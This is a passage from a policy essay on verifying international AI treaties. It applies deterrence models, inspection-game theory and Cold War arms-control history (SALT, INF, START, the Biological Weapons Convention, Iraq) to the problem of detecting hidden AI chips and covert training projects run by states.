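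An AI quantity would also have to shrink as algorithms improve. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics, and the IAEA has used nearly the same figures for decades. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the figure of 79,000 chips would fall below 9,000 within two years. The inspection plan would need regular revision, and a treaty that required all members to approve each change could quickly become outdated.

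The size of the computing limit also determines which instruments are accurate enough. If power sensors can account for the work of a million declared chips to within 1%, the work of 10,000 chips could go undetected. Those chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷. The sensors would therefore be nearly useless for enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but quite good for enforcing one of 10²⁷. Baker and colleagues likewise expect sensors to be most useful early in an agreement, before better algorithms make small amounts of computing dangerous.

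### What has been tried

No one has used all six layers together, and the percentages in these examples are assumptions, not measurements.

The personnel layers have the longest record, mostly in other fields. Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who revealed in 2016 that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million in awards. Wasil and colleagues also describe a bank's report of suspicious transactions in the early 2010s that exposed an international bribery scheme. National intelligence has also detected violations by states, and the IAEA has often learned of them from its members' agencies. The financial cases are weaker evidence about AI treaties because the whistleblowers could rely on courts and a regulator that wanted to hear from them, whereas an employee on a secret government project would be informing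 on the state itself.

Chip security features are already on the market, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot shows that the technology can protect secrets between partners who cooperate. It has been less secure against attackers. A graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Owners can't repair most hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

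Taps and sensors are further from use. Electricity meters are common, but nobody has a complete method for turning their readings into a reliable count of operations. Researchers have checked records of how a model was trained in experiments, but a cheater may be able to fake results that pass, and detecting the fakes requires further tests. The most thorough taps would have to read data inside equipment that manufacturers keep secret or package together with the chips. *A system overview* proposes a simpler design made from existing parts, which its author thinks verifiers should be able to install within weeks or months. The paper is a working draft that invites engineers to find its mistakes.

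In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about the computing inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Until then, a regime would depend mainly on physical inspections, satellites and the personnel layers. The personnel layers are the most vulnerable to evasion by a small, loyal team.

Baker and colleagues propose starting with pilot programmes and then asking leading security experts, possibly including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat the methods. Such trials could replace some of the assumed percentages with measured ones. They would be less informative about the most capable cheaters, because an agency that found a serious flaw might keep it secret so its own government could use it.

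## How likely must detection be to deter cheating?

Several incomplete checks might together have an 80% chance of exposing a secret AI project. One project in five would then escape detection, but governments may not start any if they decide that the risk isn't worth taking. That decision depends on the chance of detection, what a government could gain by cheating, and what it would suffer if other governments found out.

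Both are easiest to measure against what the government would have if it kept to the agreement. Let G be its gain if it cheats undetected, and L its loss if the others detect the violation and punish it. If the detection probability is p, cheating yields (1 − p)G − pL on average, and complying yields zero. Cheating therefore doesn't pay when

p > G/(G + L).

| Gain and loss | Detection probability needed |
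|---|---|
| The loss is nine times the gain | 10% |
| The loss equals the gain | 50% |
| The gain is nine times the loss | 90% |
| The gain is 99 times the loss | 99% |

If the stakes are modest and the penalty is severe, a regime with large gaps can deter cheating.

Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, derived a more general condition for treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, one that allows for false accusations. These weaken deterrence because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If f is the chance that the others wrongly accuse a complying state and F is that state's loss from the accusation, the condition becomes p > (G + fF)/(G + L).

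Suppose G, L and F are all equal. In the earlier example with five checks, acting on any single alarm caught 83% of violators but accused 23% of the innocent. False accusations at that rate raise the detection probability needed for deterrence from 50% to 61%, which the regime exceeds by 22 points. Following up each alarm with a closer inspection caught 75% of violators but accused almost nobody who was innocent, so the requirement stays at about 50%. This regime exceeds it by 25 points, so it deters slightly better even though it catches fewer violators.

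### When the prize is decisive

The threshold argument is strongest when a government believes that the first state to build a sufficiently powerful AI will dominate the others for good. The gain from cheating (G) is then enormous compared with any likely sanction, so the detection probability needed to deter it approaches 100%. The loss from being caught (L) may also shrink, because a state that already dominates the others can ignore an embargo.

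Even so, deterrence rises with the probability of detection without a sudden jump. A detection probability of p can deter a government whose gain from cheating is up to p/(1 − p) times its loss if caught. That ratio is 1 at 50%, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Raising the probability from 90% to 99% multiplies the ratio by 11, while raising it from 50% to 59% increases it by less than half. The last few percentage points add far more deterrence than earlier ones, but they matter only when a government's potential gain is that large relative to its loss.

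G also has to account for the chance that an undetected project fails. In its Plan A scenario, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project stays hidden and advances fast enough to win at less than 10%, and concludes that such a project wouldn't be worth trying. But that depends on how much the government values victory relative to the penalty. If the chance of winning is 10% and every failure brings the full penalty, a government that values victory at more than nine times the penalty should still try. The threshold is lower if some failed projects are never discovered.

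One reader of the plan objected that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China would gain from signing and cheating whatever happened to its secret project. But the agreement slows America whether or not China cheats, so the slowdown is not part of G. The slowdown gives China a reason to sign in bad faith, but not to run a secret project.

No government knows its rival's G and L exactly. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) considers three kinds of partner: one that would comply without any checks, one that would cheat unless the risk of detection were high enough, and one that no available system could deter. Verification changes only the second partner's behaviour. Weissenberger shows that the verifier ends up much worse off if the chance of detection falls even slightly below the level needed to deter that partner, so he considers some margin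 above it natural.

When a government is unsure how likely detection must be to deter its rival, extra checks increase deterrence more gradually. Suppose the government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival would comply anyway and a 10% chance that nothing would deter it. In the remaining 60% of cases, the detection probability needed to deter the rival is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 90%. A detection probability of 50% then gives a 30% chance of compliance, 70% gives a 60% chance, and 90% gives a 90% chance. Raising it above 90% would not improve deterrence, but it would catch more of the violators who can't be deterred.

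### How much would a cheater hide?

A government that cheats also decides how much to hide. A larger project could bring larger gains, but it needs more chips, electricity and staff, so it is easier to find. The table shows an invented example in which the penalty L is 100 units whatever the size of the project.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Gain if undetected | Chance of detection | Chance needed to deter | Average result for the cheater |
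|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0% | 1% | +1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20% | 9% | −12 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 60% | 50% | −20 |
| 500,000 | 400 | 85% | 80% | −25 |

This government would hide 1,000 chips and never get caught. The regime would not prevent cheating, but it would limit the gain to 1 instead of 400. It would need a high probability of detection only for projects large enough to matter, and it could ignore the smallest ones.

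On the same figures, such a regime could fail if the chance of detecting the largest project fell from 85% to 75%. That project would then yield +25 on average, and the government would choose it. Better algorithms could also make a smaller project worthwhile. If 10,000 chips could do what 100,000 do now, hiding them would gain 100 with only a 20% risk of detection, for an average of +60. Verifiers would then need a 50% chance of detecting a project of that size, whereas 20% is enough now.

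Dividing a large project into small pieces doesn't necessarily make it as hard to detect as a small project. If 100,000 chips are spread over 100 sites, each with a 1% chance of discovery, the chance that someone discovers at least one site is 63%. The cheater would also have to keep the discovery of one site from leading investigators to the others.

Lippitz and Strait use a similar model for weapons. A state assigns its first missiles to the most important targets, so each additional missile is worth less than the one before, and the state stops building when the next one costs more than it is worth. Hiding production raises the cost of every illegal missile, so verification can make a violation smaller even if it doesn't prevent it. This effect may be weaker for AI, since extra chips could become *more* valuable as a project approaches the amount needed for a dangerous model.

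The cost of hiding a project also lowers the detection probability needed for deterrence. If hiding it costs c, whether or not the cheater is caught, the required probability falls to (G − c)/(G + L). With G and L both at 100 and c at 30, it falls from 50% to 35%. Many American experts in the 1980s expected the Soviet Union to prevent any inspection from finding a violation. Lippitz and Strait point out that inspections might still deter cheating, partly because preparing to defeat them would be expensive.

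### Inspectors with too few visits

Mathematicians have studied since the early 1960s how an inspector should use limited resources against someone trying to avoid detection. *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an *inspection game* as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may want to break. Each side chooses its actions with the other's likely choices in mind. Early studies focused on a nuclear test ban, and later ones on accounting for nuclear material and on broader disarmament treaties.

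Suppose there are ten registered data centres and enough inspectors for one visit a month. If the inspectors visit the sites in a fixed order, the operator of a site they have just left can cheat for nine months without risk. If they choose a site at random each month, every site has a 10% chance of a visit that month. That is enough to deter a one-month violation if a visit would reveal it and the penalty is more than nine times the gain.

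*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that could be nuclear tests. A cheater who can count the visits can exploit this limit. Suppose an inspector has one visit to use at a site over two months, and a violation takes one month. If the visit comes in the first month, the operator can cheat safely in the second. When G equals L, the inspector's best plan is to visit in the first month with a probability of one third, and the operator still gains a third of G on average.

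The inspector would do better to toss a coin each month to decide whether to visit. The average is still one visit in two months, but after a visit in the first month, the operator can no longer assume that the second is safe. The operator always faces a 50% risk, so any penalty greater than the gain would deter it. If an AI agreement allowed each side exactly 20 surprise inspections a year, cheating would be safe from inspection after the twentieth. The agreement could avoid this by limiting only the average number of inspections and letting each side keep the actual number for any year secret.

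When one agency covers several countries, it must also decide whether to spread its inspectors out. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyses this problem for two inspected parties, with the International Atomic Energy Agency in mind. The better choice depends on how the chance of detection rises with effort. Suppose half the team would have a 10% chance of finding a violation in a country and the whole team a 60% chance. Splitting the team between two countries gives a 10% chance in each, while sending everyone to one of them at random gives a 30% chance in each overall. If half the team had a 40% chance, splitting it would be better. Searches for hidden chips may favour concentration, because a small team might not be able to follow up enough leads to find anything.

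A right to inspect suspicious sites can also reduce the chance of detection. Lippitz and Strait warn that a verifier may start to demand confirmation from an inspection before it accuses anyone, which gives the cheater a chance to refuse entry or move the evidence. If intelligence alone would expose half of all secret projects, and inspections confirm only 60% of those, the overall chance of detection falls from 50% to 30%. But inspectors can also follow up leads too weak to justify an accusation on their own. If another 40% of projects leave such leads and inspections confirm 60% of them, the total rises to 54%.

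Verifiers also have to keep inspecting after they appear to have succeeded. Weissenberger notes that once the threat of detection has made a partner comply, the verifier is tempted to stop inspecting, since checks cost money and can produce false alarms. If the partner expects this, it has no reason to comply. A treaty that fixes budgets and inspection rates years in advance makes the promise of continued inspection more believable.

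### Finding out in time

*Breakout time* is how long a state needs, after it starts breaking an agreement, to gain the advantage the agreement was meant to prevent. In the deterrence condition, p should be the probability that the violation is detected early enough for the other parties to respond before the state gains that advantage.

Suppose a covert project takes 24 months, other parties have a 5% chance of discovering it each month, and they need six months to agree on a response and carry it out. The chance of discovery over the whole project is 71%, but the chance of discovery in the first 18 months, while there is still time to respond, is 60%. If better methods shorten the project to nine months, discovery has to come in the first three, and the chance falls to 14%. Cutting the response time from six months to three would raise that to 26% without any more inspections.

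A government could also break out openly, using its declared chips. In the earlier example, a country that had perfected its methods in secret could train a dangerous model on its 40 million declared chips in about ten weeks. Other governments would know at once, because it would have to expel the inspectors or disable the monitoring first. Even if coverage and detection were both 100%, deterrence would depend entirely on what the other governments could do in those ten weeks.

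*Additional research for Plan A* mentions a criticism by Tom Davidson, who calls the large stock of legal chips in Plan A "dry tinder". The agreement would keep those chips away from the most dangerous research, but their owners could quickly redirect them if the agreement broke down. One remedy is to limit the number of chips instead of relying so heavily on limits on algorithms. This would lengthen the breakout time, but it would also make any hidden stock a larger share of the total.

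### What happens after detection?

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in the early 1960s that governments were paying too much attention to detection. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) held that the risk of detection might not deter a state unless it also feared that the consequences would outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts Iklé's warning that a violator might expect to discourage the other parties from reacting, get round their reaction or put up with it.

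His point is easy to add to the deterrence condition. If the others respond to a detected violation with probability r, and a violator that they don't punish keeps its gain, the condition becomes

p × r > G/(G + L).

Suppose cheating is 90% likely to be detected, but there is only a 50% chance that anyone will act on it. The chance of being caught and penalized is then 45%, which isn't enough to deter a government that would gain as much by getting away with cheating as it would lose if penalized. Perfect detection would raise that chance only to 50%, while making a response 80% likely would raise it to 72% with the same monitoring. If the gain were 99 times the penalty, detection and response would each have to be at least 99% likely.

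Iklé also distinguished between two kinds of military response. *Restorative* measures return the injured side to roughly where it would have been without the agreement. For AI, this could mean the other parties resume their own training. Iklé described the cheater's view of this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the cheater doesn't mind returning to an open race, L is zero and only certainty of detection removes its incentive to cheat. If it prefers the agreement to a race, losing the agreement is itself a penalty. Restoration may also be incomplete, because the cheater keeps whatever lead it built in secret.

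*Punitive* measures leave the violator worse off than if there had been no agreement. Iklé thought they would deter better, but the states that impose them must make what he called a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and risking fiercer military competition. He also doubted that political and economic sanctions would last, since an injured state might not want to endanger other policies over a past violation.

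Roberts was somewhat more optimistic 40 years later. He thought governments had become better at targeting sanctions, and many treaties now had bodies to deal with violations. But he noticed that states show little interest in enforcing rules against cheating that doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian ones did little about Iraq's. He added that many of Washington's friends and allies distrusted its evidence, although some may have found it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing the cheats. An American claim to have found a hidden Chinese data centre could meet the same distrust, especially if the proof came from a secret source.

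States could prepare the response before anyone cheats. One option suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview on Plan A is for each side to hold a switch that can disable the other's new data centres. Another is for the United States to build data centres in Mongolia and China to build them in Canada, where the rival could destroy them with less risk of a world war. Either arrangement would make a response faster and more likely, but neither would work against hidden chips. A government might also worry that its rival would use the switch during an unrelated crisis, which would count as a very harmful false accusation in the deterrence condition.

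### Would fear of AI make enforcement easier?

MIRI expects leaders who feared extinction to threaten members of an agreement as well as countries that stay outside it. If the existing checks left too much doubt, these leaders would spend billions on better ones and demand more intrusive access. MIRI calls this "verification at gunpoint". The suspected state would have to show that it wasn't building superintelligence or risk losing its AI infrastructure.

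This raises both r and L in the deterrence condition. A commenter on Plan A estimated that, in a world that has dismantled its most advanced chip factories, espionage would have an over 70% chance of uncovering a covert project, and thought that the other powers would then very probably bomb it. If bombing were certain, a 70% chance of detection would deter any government whose gain was less than about 2.3 times its loss. The 70% is a guess, and bombing would be less certain if the violator had nuclear weapons.

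The same commenter thought that if governments were frightened enough to sign such an agreement, neither the United States nor China would be likely to want a covert project. Suppose a government values success at 100 and losing control of its own AI at −1,000. If it sees a 5% chance of losing control, its expected gain from an undetected project is 45. At 10%, the expected gain is −10, so it has no reason to cheat even without verification.

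Another commenter replied that fear doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. The United States and China could each still gain power over the other by building an AI somewhat more capable than would be best for both together. If they thought AI was more dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would still want to exceed it.

These arguments can both be right, because they apply to violations of different sizes. Fear discourages a leap to superintelligence, which could kill the people who attempt it. It does less to discourage a small step past the limit, because the violator would keep the whole advantage and share a slight extra risk with the rest of the world. Both sides also have to be afraid. A government that is confident it can control whatever it builds still expects a large G, and its rivals can't easily tell how confident it is.

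## How did arms control work with incomplete verification?

The United States signed nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union without expecting to detect every violation. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied an ability nobody could have. They asked whether verification was "adequate" and rated their confidence on a five-step scale from very low to high.

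### Adequate and effective verification

*The politics of verification*, from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes the standard the United States used in the 1970s. A treaty was adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any cheating that created a significant military risk, early enough for the United States to respond effectively. In 1977 Congress made adequate verification a legal requirement for arms control agreements.

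Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, argued that a cheater faced a "double bind". Cheating small enough to stay hidden would bring too little military benefit to justify the political risk, and cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time. When a senator compared "adequate" verification to a husband telling his wife he had been "adequately faithful", Brown replied that her reaction would depend on the alternative. In arms control, the alternative was usually to have no treaty.

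The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Paul Nitze, its senior arms control adviser, defined the new standard at Senate hearings on a treaty to ban intermediate-range nuclear missiles (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). If the other side exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States had to detect the violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate danger.

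The two standards are very similar. The Reagan administration worried more about small or ambiguous violations, but SIPRI considers the change in wording largely symbolic. Neither standard required the United States to observe every missile.

In a December 1987 speech, reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union could hide a missile somewhere on its territory. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of ruling that out, and the United States didn't want to give Soviet inspectors the same right. But the Soviet Union couldn't test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being detected. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, likewise said that the Soviet Union could hide several weapons but not "an effective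 military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

This standard depends on what counts as significant. SIPRI describes a proposed ban on producing nuclear bomb material. By one definition, verification would have been adequate if monitors could detect secret production equal to 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. Production at that rate, 1% a year, would hardly have changed the military balance but would have supplied enough material for at least 1,000 bombs. Brown expected that a president who accepted such a margin would be on the front page of the *New York Times*.

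### Three inspections or seven

In the talks on a complete nuclear test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the number of inspections. Seismic stations could detect many underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes. The United States at first wanted the right to inspect every unidentified event. It later asked for 20 inspections a year, then eight, then seven, and was secretly willing to accept six. The Soviet Union at first accepted none, then accepted three, and would not go higher.

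War on the Rocks points out that each government based its number of inspections on a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not on seismology. Suppose analysts could narrow the suspicious events to ten a year, one of which was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 30% chance of finding it, and seven a 70% chance. If the penalty for getting caught was three times the gain from the test, a 25% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. A growing number of American experts thought three inspections would deter cheating, but senators who wanted proof of compliance would not have been satisfied even with seven.

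The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the number of inspections, the inspection procedures or the wording of a nuclear test ban treaty. In 1963 they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, which both countries legally continued.

A later treaty limited the size of underground nuclear tests, and uncertain measurements led the United States to falsely accuse the Soviet Union of breaking it. Hafemeister, who worked on the issue at the State Department, recalls that in 1987 American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. President Reagan sided with the agencies that thought it had. President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, after better measurements and a correction for the geology of the Soviet test site.

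### Counting missiles from space

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972, one on missiles that could reach the other country and one on missile defences. The Soviet Union refused inspections because it feared espionage, so the two sides relied on national technical means, chiefly satellites. With these they could count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile. The missile agreement therefore limited launchers rather than warheads.

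*SALT II* (1979), an academic paper from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, argues that this was enough for the next treaty. A new missile had to go through development, testing, production and deployment, and American sensors had a reasonable chance of detecting each stage. Even if that chance were only 50%, a missile would have about a 6% chance of getting through all four stages unseen, assuming that hiding one stage didn't make it easier to hide the next. A major weapon also took at least ten years to go from research to deployment, so observers would have many opportunities to detect it.

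Verification still had gaps. Satellites couldn't distinguish a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one. After the United States lost its listening posts in Iran, Brown estimated it would need about a year to recover enough capability to verify SALT II. The New York Times reported that he suggested the interruption would not be decisive.

American monitors detected suspected violations. The clearest was a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty on missile defences. Washington also accused Moscow of developing a second new long-range missile, the SS-25, when SALT II allowed only one. Hafemeister judges that the radar was not militarily significant, because it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argues that both violations were significant and that verification had failed to deter them.

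The United States never ratified SALT II. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter and then Reagan agreed to observe its terms as long as Moscow did the same. Reagan abandoned this policy in May 1986. In the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, he gave a continuing pattern of Soviet violations as his main reason. Satellite evidence was enough to start an argument about compliance, but not to settle how much the violations mattered.

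### Counting missiles on the ground

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the missiles and watch the other side destroy them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the inspectors had no role in finding secret sites. Both countries relied on satellites and other intelligence for that.

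The Senate approved the INF treaty even though American agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports Senator Jesse Helms's claim that the Soviets could have up to 300 more than the 650 they had declared. Helms relied on Defense Intelligence Agency estimates, while the State Department and the CIA accepted the Soviet figure. If there were 300 more, the declaration covered only 68% of the total.

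By the end of May 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, which could have carried 3,154 warheads. The United States gave up 856 warheads. But in early 1990, American officials learned that the Soviet Union had supplied 72 shorter-range SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them. They found out only when East Germany announced that it was destroying its share.

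The undeclared missiles were about 4% of all the missiles involved, but 23% of the SS-23s. The American government concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty, but that the treaty had made the West safer overall. Hafemeister adds that American negotiators had failed to ask about such arrangements, partly because they didn't want to discuss missiles that the United States shared with West Germany.

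Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed. In The Foreign Service Journal (2020), a former American official argues that this left the treaty vulnerable, and writes that Washington learned only after 2010 of Russian activity that violated it. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes the responses that U.S. officials then considered, including new American missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019. The treaty had removed a whole class of missiles for about two decades, but it couldn't stop Russia from building new ones later.

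The START treaties were harder to verify because they limited the number of long-range weapons instead of banning a type. Inspectors had to show that there were too many missiles, whereas a single missile would prove a violation of a ban. New START, which entered into force in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Ifft writes in a Deep Cuts working paper that both governments had high confidence in their counts of deployed missiles and warheads. So a few inspections, combined with detailed declarations and satellites, could provide a lot of assurance about declared weapons.

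That assurance lasted only as long as the two governments cooperated. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Nobody had discovered a secret Russian arsenal. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from a research centre in Vienna, warns that future negotiators may lack the skills to design new verification systems because arms control has stalled.

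### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had almost no verification. Its members promised only to consult one another and cooperate if problems arose. SIPRI quotes a 1976 American assessment that acknowledged violations would be hard to detect in closed societies. It still favoured the convention, on the grounds that biological weapons were of doubtful use and would not change the balance between nuclear powers.

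The Soviet government evidently thought biological weapons were useful, because it ran a very large secret programme to develop them after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The West learned much more about the programme when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

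Washington had accepted weak verification because it expected cheating to bring little benefit, but Moscow judged the benefit to be greater. A government could make the same mistake with AI by dismissing a hidden cluster as too small to matter when another government sees it as a route to a decisive lead.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system. War on the Rocks explains that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors would need access to many legitimate businesses. Disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls also helped defeat later negotiations.

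### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA was inspecting the nuclear facilities Iraq had declared, but its inspection system was not designed to find secret ones. Baker writes that Iraq used undeclared facilities and nearly succeeded in making nuclear weapons. The 1991 Gulf War interrupted the programme, and inspectors uncovered much of it afterwards.

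Governments responded by creating the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and lets its inspectors request access to almost any location in a country, with some restrictions. At a suspicious site, they can wipe surfaces with a cloth and test the cloth for traces of nuclear material. Many countries have not accepted the protocol, and in those countries the IAEA does not claim to have ruled out secret facilities.

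Even with these powers, inspectors rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies about where to look. Other governments then trust the inspectors' findings more than the original tip.

Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used systems, which include IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, INF and START inspections, and the global sensor network for detecting nuclear tests. Earlier IAEA safeguards repeatedly missed secret facilities, but other people discovered them, or governments abandoned them, before the programmes produced a weapon. This record is good evidence that incomplete verification can work, but there are reasons for caution in applying it to AI.

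### Which treaties never got signed?

Governments tend to sign the agreements they expect to be able to verify. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, for example, left out underground tests, which were the hardest to identify. The success rate among signed treaties is therefore higher than it would be among all proposed treaties.

Suppose negotiators consider 20 agreements. Ten are easy to verify and would succeed 90% of the time, and ten are hard to verify and would succeed 20% of the time. If governments sign eight of the easy ones and one of the hard ones, about 82% of those should succeed on average, compared with 55% if they had signed all 20. A treaty to limit AI might belong in the hard group, especially if it covered research or small clusters.

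Governments also prefer agreements they intend to keep anyway. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear weapons had no verification system of its own. American intelligence agencies thought they could not confidently verify Russian compliance once an older treaty expired, but they expected Russia to comply because maintaining a larger arsenal would cost too much. Compliance with such a treaty is weak evidence of whether verification can stop a government that wants to cheat.

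A third problem is that the record can include only discovered violations, so "no known major failure" does not mean that there were none. The biological weapons convention would have looked successful until evidence of the Soviet programme emerged. One American sceptic liked to say, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." SIPRI calls this a tautology, and it could justify suspicion of any treaty, however good the evidence.

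However, officials sometimes say that an agreement can't be verified when they oppose it for other reasons, so some of the treaties that governments rejected might have been verifiable. In the first SALT talks, President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. According to SIPRI, the chief American negotiator thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse.

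A government can also sign an agreement that it knows it can't verify well. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) advises American officials to be honest about this in such cases, and says the agreement may still be in the country's interest. The Biological Weapons Convention is this section's clearest example, and it had the worst known violation. That fits the view that weak verification is dangerous, but one case can't show how often such agreements fail.

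### Would one hidden AI project matter more?

A few hidden missiles made little difference during the Cold War because both sides already had thousands of nuclear weapons. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued in 1961 that small violations would matter more as arsenals shrank. Ten secret weapons add 0.2% to an arsenal of 5,000, but 20% to an arsenal of 50. States would therefore need more inspection as they approached complete disarmament.

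A halt on AI development is close to the low end of Wiesner's scale, where gaps in verification are most dangerous, because a hidden project's competitors would have stopped advancing. Plan A is closer to the high end because it lets monitored developers continue.

SIPRI doubts that real governments behave as Wiesner predicted. He expected demands for verification to ease as arsenals grew, but they became stricter as the superpowers built more weapons after 1961. SIPRI suggests that suspicion rises with the number of weapons. If so, governments that had agreed to reduce their AI programmes might also trust each other more. That trust could make an agreement politically easier to keep, but it wouldn't reduce what a hidden project could do.

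The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles even though verification left some doubt, but the United States kept many other weapons. Nitze said that about 4,000 nuclear warheads would remain in Europe, some of which could reach deep into the Soviet Union. These weapons would still have strongly deterred the use of a hidden Soviet missile. Nuclear weapons might also deter a government from openly using a secret AI system. They would be less useful against a system that had escaped human control, or that gave its owner an advantage without an obvious attack.

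A hidden missile force would also weaken from a lack of testing, since radar could detect test flights. Without tests, Soviet commanders would gradually lose confidence in their missiles. But a secret AI project can test its models inside a building, and better algorithms could make it more dangerous even as its chips wear out.

Another difference, according to War on the Rocks, is that some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side accepted that the other could destroy it, and neither expected a small advantage to change that. If governments expect the winner of an AI race to gain a lasting monopoly, they have less reason to accept limits. The comparison with nuclear weapons is still useful for designing inspections, but it doesn't show that governments will want an agreement.

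Time is probably the biggest difference between arms control and AI when applying Nitze's test. According to the Mershon paper, a new missile would take at least ten years, whereas a training run may take only months. A declassified National Reconnaissance Office study notes that the 1972 and 1974 agreements came nearly a decade after the weapons they covered had been developed. By then, American analysts had years of experience observing those weapons. Monitors of an AI agreement would have to watch a technology that was still changing quickly.

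Governments could still apply Nitze's test to AI, but they would first have to decide how much hidden computing is significant. Military planners could estimate that threshold for missiles from experience, but estimates of what a hidden stock of computing could do still differ by several years.

### Which nuclear methods would work for chips?

Baker thinks that inspectors could adapt many nuclear methods to large collections of specialised chips. Some would transfer better than others:

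| Nuclear method | Possible use for AI | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declared inventories | Owners report how many chips they have and where | Owners can leave some out |
| Serial numbers | Inspectors match each chip to the registry | A cheater may copy a chip's identity |
| Seals and cameras | Inspectors can tell whether anyone has moved the chips | They don't show what the chips are computing |
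| Permanent monitors at factory exits | Inspectors count new chips as they leave | Chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles |
| Traces of nuclear material | No close equivalent | Chips don't leave radioactive particles behind |
| Radar tracking of missile tests | No close equivalent | Developers can test models indoors |

The methods that transfer best are the ones for counting declared items. The ones that reveal secret work transfer worst.

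Counting chips might be affordable. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting them in data centres would cost about as much as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less. The IAEA spent around $150 million on verification in 2022. Baker's estimate covers only direct inspection costs and assumes that consumer chips can't be used to get around the rules.

Baker concludes that with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying limits on AI chips would be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. But Baker compares the difficulties one at a time, and an AI agreement could face several together, such as secret sites, privately owned equipment and a short time to respond. No single nuclear treaty involved that combination. The comparison also uses nuclear systems that governments adopted and that succeeded, so it has the same selection problem.

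Baker recommends beginning with an incomplete system that inspectors could expand quickly if governments became more worried. The strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. IAEA inspections began with research reactors and later covered all declared nuclear facilities, while American and Soviet inspectors gained experience with intermediate-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones. An early AI registry could train inspectors and establish rights of access even if it missed too many chips to support a halt.

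But governments gave the IAEA its broader powers only after they learned of Iraq's secret programme, which had not yet produced a bomb. An AI agreement might not get such a warning, because the first violation everyone notices could be a finished system. States that start with weak verification would therefore have to agree in advance on when to strengthen it, for example once hidden chips could train a model above a certain size.

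## Why do states refuse the access that fuller coverage needs?

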